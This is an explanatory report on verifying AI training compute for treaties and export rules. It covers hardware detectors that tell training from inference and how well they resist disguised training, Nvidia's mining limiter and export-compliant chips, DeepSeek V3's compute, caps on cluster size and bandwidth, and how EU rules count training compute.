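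Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason that training should be hard to hide. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as only reading it. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text the chip has processed, and a chip that reads three times as much text for customers uses about as much energy as one that trains.

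The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic isn't enough to identify training either. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had ratios in the same range as training. The classifier therefore relies on how the measurements change over time.

These results assume that nobody has falsified the counters. Rahman and Tajdari partly checked the power readings by plugging a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug. Over 13 undisguised workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported.

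### Accuracy, F1 and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading if one kind of work makes up most of the test, because a classifier that always picks the most common label will score well.

Researchers therefore also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged windows that really contain training, 97.4% in the June study. Recall is the share of training windows that the classifier flags, 98.9%. F1 combines the two:

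F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Training windows in the June study have an F1 of 0.981. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector that catches all training but has a precision of 10% has an F1 of only 0.18. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each kind of work, so rare kinds count as much as common ones. Rahman and Tajdari report a macro F1 of 0.982.

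The false-alarm rate, 3.06% in this study, is the share of non-training windows that the classifier flags as training. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how common training is, but it does depend on which non-training jobs the researchers chose.

### Why the weight update gives training away

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured one H200 from outside, using a coil clamped around its power cables to sense changes in current. They took ten million readings per second for five seconds at a time. An inspector could own such a probe, so the operator's software would be unable to alter the readings.

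For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three ordinary forms of training, 680 in total. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Of the 930 recordings, 510 are of training.

One random forest separated AI work from other work, and a second separated training from inference. Both used 30 features of the signal, none of which depends on its overall strength. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the forests on models left out of their training examples and got 97% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.955. A program that always answered "training" would have an accuracy of 55% and a macro F1 of 0.24. The very fast sampling was largely unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings per second.

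The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the tensor cores busy. A program called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. During this update, the chip fetches each weight and its gradient from memory, does a few operations on them and writes the new weight back.

The toy chip from the first section performs about 1.2 billion operations in the forward and backward passes. If the weight update takes ten operations per weight, the chip's 500,000 weights need only five million, or 0.4% as many. The chip probably spends most of the update moving data while its tensor cores wait. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, and in their recordings the update appears as a brief dip in current, with more of the signal at low frequencies. Inference has no such dip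 because the weights don't change.

The experiment favoured the detector in three ways. Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted the training jobs so that every recording contained at least one complete weight update. If a larger run updates its weights every 20 seconds, a random five-second recording will include an update only about a quarter of the time. The inference recordings covered only reading text, although a chip serving customers also generates answers. Finally, all 930 recordings came from the same physical chip.

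### How often the detectors caught disguised training

In both studies, researchers then acted as the operator and tried to make training look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of creating new disguises, retraining the classifier and trying again, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once trained on examples of a family, the classifier detected that family every time. When trained without any disguises, it missed one family completely and detected some others every time.

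For a treaty, it matters most whether the classifier can catch disguises that inspectors have never encountered. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out one family of disguises at a time and training the classifier on the others. On average, it caught 95.2% of the unseen disguises that they had designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when they included those designed with access. It caught less than 90% of the disguises in five of the 20 families. In the final round, when the evaders could study the classifier's inner workings, it caught 43% to 87% of the new disguises, even after retraining on the others from that round.

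Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings, with four disguises. When they trained the detector on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four. For the other disguise, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a second test aimed at the weight update raised this to at least 98%. They set this test so that it added no false alarms on one group of recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

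When tested on familiar disguises but an unfamiliar model, the detector caught at least 86% of cases of the hardest disguise and all cases of the others. Unfamiliar disguises were therefore a bigger problem than unfamiliar models. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the reported cases, which might discourage a company more than a state.

A determined operator can choose the disguise that works best, so the average detection rate across disguises overestimates how often inspectors would catch them. The lowest rates, 43% and 48%, are more relevant, and other people might devise better disguises. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless conclude that defenders have the advantage, particularly when training uses several chips. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, but they tested only single machines with up to eight chips.

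### Checking a declaration instead of recognising training

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on new recordings from an H200. The detector trained with disguised examples labelled every window of prefill, the stage in which a model reads a customer's question, as training. The detector trained without them labelled only 2.4% of prefill windows as training, but it completely missed one hidden training run that the other detector caught.

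Prefill understandably causes trouble, since it resembles the forward pass of training. Tensor core speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits the generation of an answer. Kimpson's equipment also sampled more slowly, and the model was much smaller, with 168 million weights, so the comparison isn't a clean replication. Still, an inspector could not have told from either detector which kind of mistake to expect.

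Kimpson's alternative needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the inspectors record the chip doing it. A program learns what this work looks like and flags anything that differs too much. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceed it. To reduce false alarms, the program sounds an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

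The test used 23.4 hours of recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% in which it was idle. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, and the test day included no prefill.

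The method depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. In one experiment, Kimpson gave the program recordings of answer generation only, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This failure would be obvious. In another, Kimpson used idle recordings in setting the threshold but left them out of the program's examples. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

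Inspectors can detect this second failure by running known training on the chip. The working program flagged all of it, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Inspectors also have to watch the recordings being made, because if the chip does any training during them, the program can come to accept training. The recordings should cover several days, since a program using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the answer generation on other days.

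| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Unseen disguises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, once a second | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 95% on average without access to the detector, 43–87% in the hardest round |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | One H200 | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth (at least 98% with the extra test) |
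| Kimpson | Current, 200,000 times a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best in the two earlier studies or adapt any disguise to the new detector.

### More detailed and more suspicious measurements

A device could collect much more detail about each kernel. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this to oversee inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, its system reads 24 counters per kernel and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. But it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. This may be acceptable for an occasional inspection, but not for continuous monitoring. The accuracy isn't comparable with the figures above because the system distinguishes between kinds of inference, not between inference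 and training.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator may have altered both the host computer and the chip, so no counter can be trusted. Instead of relying on counters, an outside computer sends the chip puzzles and times its answers. The answers arrive late if the chip is busy with other work.

The experiments used four kinds of puzzle. In the first, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many processing units at once. The second multiplies large matrices, which tests the tensor cores. The third is a long chain of calculations where each step needs the previous result, so extra processing units can't speed it up.

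In the fourth puzzle, the chip has to keep a large block of random data in its fast memory and, at unpredictable moments, compute a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes longer. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds.

On a T4, a smaller and older Nvidia chip, a large language model running at the same time slowed the answers to the hash puzzle more than a small one did. On an H100, a model with 72 billion weights visibly delayed the memory test. But the competing jobs that Monfared and colleagues describe ran inference, so the experiments show how busy a chip is and how full its memory is, and not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues say they have not measured rates of false alarms or missed detections.

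The first three puzzles run continuously, which uses extra power and slows lawful work. The memory test barely slows the chip, but its 60-gigabyte block fills three quarters of an H100's memory. For the untampered chips assumed here, accurate counters would provide the same information with less overhead. The puzzles are more relevant to chips already in use.

### False alarms among 100,000 innocent chips

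Suppose inspectors take one reading from each of 101,000 chips, of which 1,000 are secretly training and the rest do only permitted work. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, they will flag about 3,000 innocent chips. At the June study's recall of 98.9%, they will also flag 989 of the chips that are training. Precision, the share of flagged chips that are actually training, is therefore about 25%. The same detector had a precision of 97% in the study because about half of the study's windows came from training, compared with about 1% of the chips here.

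Flagging a chip only if several readings in a row are positive can reduce false alarms. How much it helps depends on how independent the errors are. If they are fully independent, two readings would reduce the false alarms to 3% of 3%, or 90 chips, and three readings would leave about three chips. If the errors all come from 3% of the chips doing a kind of work that the classifier always gets wrong, more readings would not help.

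| Positive readings required | Innocent chips flagged if errors are independent | Innocent chips flagged if each chip's error always repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 in a row | 90 | 3,000 |
| 3 in a row | 3 | 3,000 |

Errors in different windows are neither fully independent nor fully correlated, but there are good reasons to expect them to be far from independent. A chip that serves customers may do similar work for hours, so whatever confused the classifier in one window is probably still there in the next. The detector that labelled all prefill as training would have done so however often Kimpson repeated the reading. Consecutive windows may also overlap, as in Kimpson's monitor, which starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of data.

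Conditions can also change from day to day. Kimpson's program flagged 0.1% of windows from an idle chip on one day and 9% the next. An error rate measured on one day may therefore be wrong for every reading taken the following day.

Errors on different chips can also be correlated. If a company uses 100,000 chips to run the same model in the same way, the classifier may flag almost none of them or almost all of them. An average false-alarm rate of 3% could mean that 3% of each company's chips raise an alarm, or that every chip does at 3% of companies. To estimate the rate, inspectors would therefore learn more from 100 different lawful jobs than from 100 readings of one job.

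A long run also doesn't automatically give inspectors many separate chances to detect a disguise, because a disguise that works well in one window may work just as well in the next ten. A disguise that escapes 57% of readings would escape ten readings in a row less than 1% of the time, but that calculation assumes the readings are independent.

Under automatic enforcement, even independent errors can stop lawful jobs. If a job needs 16 chips and each has a 3% chance of being wrongly halted, there is a 39% chance that at least one halts, which may stop the whole job. The 39% is for a single reading, and a day has 2,880 half-minute windows.

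A detector that only reports alarms would still produce a lot of work. Kimpson's test had one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but the rate would have to be much lower before people could investigate every alarm. Inspectors could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more training.

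### What a correct label leaves out

Even a detector that made no errors would identify only the kind of work on one chip. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all 117 chip-hours in the June study come to about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the 10²² at which supervision begins in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Every training run in the study would therefore have been too small for that rule, but a perfect detector would still have flagged them all.

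These studies also did not record a chip during a run across many machines. Such a chip might well be easier to recognise, because large runs involve a lot of communication. But the label would be the same whether the run used two machines or 2,000, and it doesn't show who owns the model or whether the run has a licence.

Could power at least show how much computation took place? Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this with A100s, the generation before the H100. They write a chip's power at time *t* as

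*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*)

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*₀ is the power that the machine uses for everything else. An outside meter measures only *P*. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being multiplied, so many different amounts of computation are consistent with the same power reading.

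They then calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a meter reading could not rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, so a reading could not rule out hidden work exceeding that full-speed maximum. With the strictest extra conditions they considered, including inspectors who can rerun the declared work, the fraction fell to 0.059.

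That is a large improvement, but 16,000 chips running for 30 days at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each can perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the same 5.9% applied to them, it would come to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the draft treaty's cap on a training run.

Measuring a whole building's power captures the combined activity of its chips but has similar limits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power of a data centre in which many chips compute and then exchange gradients together, about once a second. In the simulation, a meter could detect this rhythm in at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper stresses that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter, because it detects a regular schedule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

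### What counts as training in reinforcement learning

The experiments assume that each window has a correct label. That assumption is doubtful for reinforcement learning, and none of the three main studies lists a reinforcement-learning run among its recordings.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips, of which 800 generate attempts at programming problems and 200 use the best attempts to update the model's weights. Generating attempts is inference, so a perfect classifier would label 800 chips as inference and 200 as training. If only operations on chips labelled as training count under the treaty, and all the chips are equally busy, 80% of the computation will go uncounted.

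A developer can also do both jobs on the same chips. Suppose each chip generates attempts for nine minutes and then trains for one. Of every 120 five-second windows, 108 are inference and 12 are training. Kimpson counts a window as training if it contains at least one complete weight update, but that rule doesn't determine how to label the chip. It would be labeled as training if one training window is enough, and as inference if the majority decides. A single random reading has a 10% chance of landing on a training window, although the whole ten minutes served one training run.

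The detector can also label a run as training when the model never changes. Kimpson recorded a run that carried out training steps but discarded every update, and the detector flagged every window of it.

A chip could classify its work as training whenever it updates weights. Under this definition, the 800 generating chips are doing inference, and an operator could move a growing share of a run onto chips it doesn't cover. A broader definition, which matches what a compute threshold is meant to limit, would count any work that influences the weights of a later model. One chip's record is not enough to apply this definition, but the operation log described earlier, which combines records from many chips, could include most of this work.

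Whether a chip's work counts as part of a training run may not be settled when the chip does it. A company might answer customers' questions in March and decide in June to train a new model on the best answers. Under the broader definition, the March computation would then become part of a training run, although the chips' records from March would be the same if the company had decided against it.

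## Chips already sold with built-in limits, and what happened

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that slowed itself down when it mined cryptocurrency. The next year it began selling AI chips in China with slower links to other chips than its usual models had, to stay under a limit in US export rules. In both products, a simple property of a single chip was used as a proxy for how the chip would be used. For the graphics card, this meant whether it would serve a gamer or a miner, and for the AI chips, whether they would help train large AI models in China.

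### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 people earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having graphics cards compute hashes until one met a target. A card's hash rate, the number of hashes it computes per second, largely determined what its owner could earn. These miners competed with gamers for the same cards.

Wuebbling (2021) announced a limit on mining with the new RTX 3060 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on Nvidia's blog. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50% if it found them. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of mining cards without display outputs. In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* extended the limiter to newly made cards of three more models, which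 were labeled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. Cards that people had already bought kept their full speed.

Ethereum mining was about as easy a case as a local rule can get. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network would have rejected any other result, so the limiter had one fixed pattern to recognise. A single card could mine on its own, so all the evidence was on that card. A false alarm only slowed someone's graphics card. AI developers, in contrast, choose their own model designs and spread training over thousands of chips, so no single chip holds all the evidence, and a false alarm could stop a lawful run.

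Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining had a poor record. Weeks after the launch, Nvidia released a driver for developers that mistakenly included internal code removing the limiter in some configurations. A later driver restored it, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) judged that the limiter eventually became "mostly, if not entirely, circumventable". It also slowed the mining of some cryptocurrencies closely related to Ethereum but did not affect others.

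It is hard to tell whether more cards reached gamers. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reported that nearly all desktop cards of the current generation had the limiter, but that the company still had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. The limiter only slowed the cards and did not count the miners using them. NVIDIA's separate mining cards earned $550 million that year, compared with $12.5 billion from gaming products, and their sales fell from $105 million to $24 million in the last quarter. Miners may have gone back to gaming cards or stopped buying.

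On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining. The next month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* relayed users' reports that Nvidia's newest drivers no longer applied the limiter. PC Gamer tested this with an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot that still used mining. The hash rate rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second. The old driver had therefore cut the card's speed by about 27%, well short of the half that Nvidia had announced for the RTX 3060. PC Gamer tested one card with one mining program, so the program may explain part of the gap.

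Nvidia accidentally removed the limiter, restored it and later dropped it, all through driver updates, so the limit depended on the company's control over its own releases. A treaty covering AI chips would have to specify who may sign updates for a guarantee processor and how many parties must agree. The limiter also lost its purpose because of a change outside the card. A detector that recognises training by the weight update, as in the experiments described earlier, could similarly become outdated if developers adopt different training methods.

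### Slower links for the Chinese market

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the rule covered only chips that crossed two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800. The second was a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes this rate as counting traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs.

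Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, with links of 400. In a Reuters story that The Express Tribune carried in November 2022, a company spokesperson said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*, citing Reuters, put the H800's chip-to-chip rate at about half the H100's. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China, and that they performed almost the same as the originals in actual AI work.

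As a limit on a single chip, reduced link speed was far better than the mining limiter. The chip's links were slower whatever work it did, so the limit needed no detector and could not raise false alarms. Its weakness was the assumption that large training runs need chips with very fast links.

### What DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s over 56 days. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, reports that the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word fragment). According to the survey, training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and 2.788 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $5.5 million.

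These figures are enough for an estimate of the run's compute. In the toy run, a chip with 500,000 weights needed about 1.2 billion operations to train on 400 examples, which comes to six operations per weight and example. The same rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰ active weights) × (1.48 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is more than three times the 10²⁴ cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so a run on chips with deliberately slowed links would have clearly violated it.

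*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has sections on overlapping computation with communication, exchanging data efficiently between servers, and storing and sending numbers in shorter formats. Overlap helps in the toy run, where each chip computes for 1.2 microseconds per step and sends its partner 400 kilobytes. The transfer takes 0.44 microseconds at the H100's 900 gigabytes per second and 0.89 at half that rate. If the chip waits for each transfer, a step takes 1.64 microseconds with fast links and 2.09 with slow ones, which is 27% longer. If the chip can work on another batch of examples during the transfer, a step takes 1.2 microseconds with either. Slower links then don't lengthen the step until the transfer takes longer than the computation.

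More generally, the compute in a run is

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the top speed of each, *t* is the length of the run and *u* is the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve on average. Link bandwidth affects only *u*, and better software can win back some of the loss. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, DeepSeek's chip-hours allow for at most 10²⁵ operations, so *u* was about one third. Chips fall short of their top speed for many reasons, and slower links were only one of them. The developer can make up for a lower *u* with more chips or more weeks, and a device that measures bandwidth would not register either.

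### Why the 2023 rule dropped bandwidth

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department removed link bandwidth from its export-control test, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The bureau explained in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it had learned some chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The change came more than a year before DeepSeek published its account of V3.

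The new test covered data-centre chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, regardless of their links. It also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they had a high "performance density", which is the score relative to the chip's area. The bureau added density so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* quotes a statement that lists the A800 and the H800 among the chips the rule covered.

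A chip's speed and density are fixed, so an exporter can look them up before shipping. Other parts of the rule need more interpretation. It exempted chips scoring below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres, which depends on the company's intentions. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. For certain chips just below the main threshold, exporters to China had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

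The Bureau of Industry and Security also cited reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. A chip in such a data centre may be where its export licence allows, while the person using it is in another country.

### Monitoring that operators already do

Companies that rent out AI chips keep records for billing, fraud detection and improving their service. Ansari lists the types of chip each customer uses, chip-hours consumed, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. He classes monitoring with these records as deployable now. Nvidia supplies management software for cluster operators. O'Gara and colleagues name DCGM, which monitors data-centre chips, UFM, which manages the network, and NCCL, a library that training programs use to exchange data between chips.

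A cloud provider's customer account links all the chips that one customer is renting, which a chip's own record does not do. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code.

Chip-hours give an upper limit on compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's V3 used almost exactly that many, but the estimate above puts its compute at a third of the threshold, so a provider watching only chip-hours would have flagged it too early. That error is tolerable for a warning that someone then investigates, but too large for an automatic halt. A customer who only uses a finished model to answer questions could also reach the same total.

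Each company's records cover only its own customers. They don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself, and Ansari points out that a customer can divide work among several providers or countries. If three providers each supplied a third of V3's chip-hours, none would have a total above 0.93 million. To find the full total, someone would have to combine the accounts and establish that they belonged to the same customer.

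A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting rule of this kind for cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Ansari regards it as evidence that such reporting is workable, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if customers tried to mislead the providers. The cluster threshold was also high, equivalent to about 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or roughly fifty times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

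Operators' software is harder to use for a treaty than for running a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues consider it the easiest source to use when the operator cooperates, but doubt that a government could require it without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it. Data centres also mix equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools, and a configuration can change after an inspection. In response to the US government's request for comments on its 2022 rule, one respondent warned that a Chinese operator could quietly expand a computer that was below the limit when the exporter checked it.

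Location reporting would address a narrower problem, the smuggling of chips through a third country. The timed, signed replies described earlier can provide evidence of a chip's location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could also restrict its own operation in a forbidden country. They also suggest that reliable location reports might let companies keep selling to countries that would otherwise face export controls. A location check cannot identify the person using the chip over the internet.

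### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The A800 and H800 had slower links but could connect to as many other chips as before. Some proposals would instead limit the group of connected chips, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions.

A fixed set is a group of chips that the manufacturer assembles into a pod. The chips can exchange data at high speed only within their pod, and bandwidth out of the pod is severely limited. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and shut down if they detect any.

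With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of its partners before exchanging data, and accepts no more than a set number of them. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change that number. If that body lowers it, the chip reduces or stops its communication.

A cap on each chip's partners limits the number of chips in a run only if someone also checks the pattern of connections. Suppose each chip accepts at most 15 partners. If 16 chips all connect to each other, they use up their allowances and the group can't grow. But if the chips form groups of 15, each has 14 partners inside its group and one connection left for a chip in another group. The cluster can then be as large as the owner likes while every chip obeys the cap. The fixed set prevents this because all its members enforce the same closed list.

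Network cards and switches receive information only about their direct neighbours, so they don't supply the missing pattern. A server's network card detects one switch, whether the cluster has 100 chips or 100,000. The pattern becomes visible only when someone combines reports from these devices, as network-management software does for an operator, or when one body approves every connection, as in the encrypted cluster design described earlier.

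Chips fail often in large clusters, and a pod that accepts only a fixed set of chips also rejects replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question. A limit on group size can also interfere with lawful inference. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses 32 linked H800s to read users' questions with V3 and its sister model R1, and groups of 144 to write the answers. Sixteen-chip pods would rule out that arrangement, even though it isn't used for training. DeepSeek would have to redesign its service for smaller groups, probably at a higher cost per answer, or run it in a facility where the treaty permits larger clusters.

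### How much bandwidth a run needs between groups

The effect of a limit on traffic between pods then depends on how little traffic is enough to train one model across them. Ordinary data parallelism requires pods to exchange data at every step. Low-communication training methods let each pod train its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods average their changes.

Suppose the pods pause while they exchange *D* bytes, after every *T* seconds of computing. If they are willing to lose a fraction *f* of their computing time, they need a bandwidth of

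*B* = *D* / (*f* × *T*)

For two pods and a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, *D* is 200 gigabytes. The table shows the bandwidth for a 10% slowdown.

| Computing time between exchanges | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| 1 minute | 267 gigabits per second |
| 10 minutes | 27 gigabits per second |
| 1 hour | 4.4 gigabits per second |
| 1 day | 0.19 gigabits per second |

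With more than two pods, each pod has to send up to twice as much. Shorter number formats reduce the amount, and one byte per weight would halve every figure.

Exchanges every ten minutes would need slightly more than the draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second between servers, and hourly exchanges would need far less. Eight groups of sixteen H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days. If they exchanged their changes every hour over 25-gigabit links, each transfer would take about two minutes, slowing the run by roughly 3%.

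The calculation covers only the time for sending data. Copies that train separately for an hour diverge, and averaging them may produce a worse model, or one that needs more computation to become as good. The effectiveness of any bandwidth limit depends mainly on how large this penalty is for the biggest models, which in turn depends on methods that are still improving. O'Gara and colleagues cited several such methods from 2024 and noted that AI developers have a strong interest in combining clusters in different places. Ordinary commercial research may therefore weaken a bandwidth limit even if nobody tries to evade it.

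Memory is a firmer constraint. The largest Llama 3 model's weights take up 810 gigabytes and its gradient takes up another 810, but a pod of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes, so it could not hold its own copy of the model during ordinary training. The developer would have to move some of the data to slower memory or split the model between pods, which would again require the pods to exchange data at every step.

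Drafters could also set the limit much lower. If each pod could send only 20 megabits per second, a 200-gigabyte exchange would take 22 hours. A text service with a million conversations a day, at ten kilobytes each, would need only about 1 megabit per second on average. But loading a new 200-gigabyte model would also take 22 hours, and a video service might not work at all. This limit would suit pods that run the same text model for months, but few data centres work that way.

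O'Gara and colleagues expect better low-communication training to weaken limits on cluster size and reports about whole runs the most, and licensing less, because a chip stops when its licence expires, however it communicates. The draft treaty also counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, even over slow links. To apply that clause, someone has to decide whether two groups of chips that exchange one large file a day are training the same model.

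## Treaty questions that need human judgment

If every chip in a training run kept an accurate record, an operation log added the records up, and the developer hid nothing, inspectors would know every operation behind the model. They could still disagree about whether the run was lawful, because rules on training compute also depend on facts that chips do not measure, namely whether a dataset is public, why an experiment ended, and on whose behalf a company did the work.

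### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate this total.

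As a general rule, developers count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). If the synthetic data is not public, discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. If the developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them also counts.

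The European Commission then lists work that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning
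- recomputing activations to save memory

On the chip, much of this work looks the same as work that counts. To save memory, a program can delete activations after the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. The toy chip from the first section would then perform about 1.6 billion operations per step instead of 1.2 billion, and the developer could leave the extra 0.4 billion out of its count. A reward model's weights change during training just as the main model's do, so a detector that looks for weight updates would flag both.

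Distillation can create a much larger gap between an operation log and the legal total. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a large model, then 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a small one on its answers. If the answers arrive with their log, the small model's chips will report at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the small model's total excludes the large model's training and may be far below the threshold.

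### One run with three totals

Consider a developer whose chips perform 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations while producing one model. The figures below are invented.

| Work | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating ten equal batches of private synthetic data, of which the developer uses one | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Disputed |
| Recomputing activations | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
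| Trial runs that teach engineers which settings work | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Testing the model | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

Pre-training and fine-tuning come to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the result depends on how many of the ten batches count. If the developer planned to generate ten and keep the best, the case resembles the Commission's example of 100 samples, so all ten count and the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If nine of the batches were failed experiments from which the engineers learned how to make the tenth, only the tenth counts, and the total is 7.2 × 10²⁴.

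In both cases, the chips' records contain ten batches, one of which went into training. A log of the programs might help tell the cases apart, since engineers who learn from a failure usually change something before trying again. But someone would still have to decide how large a change makes the next batch a new experiment.

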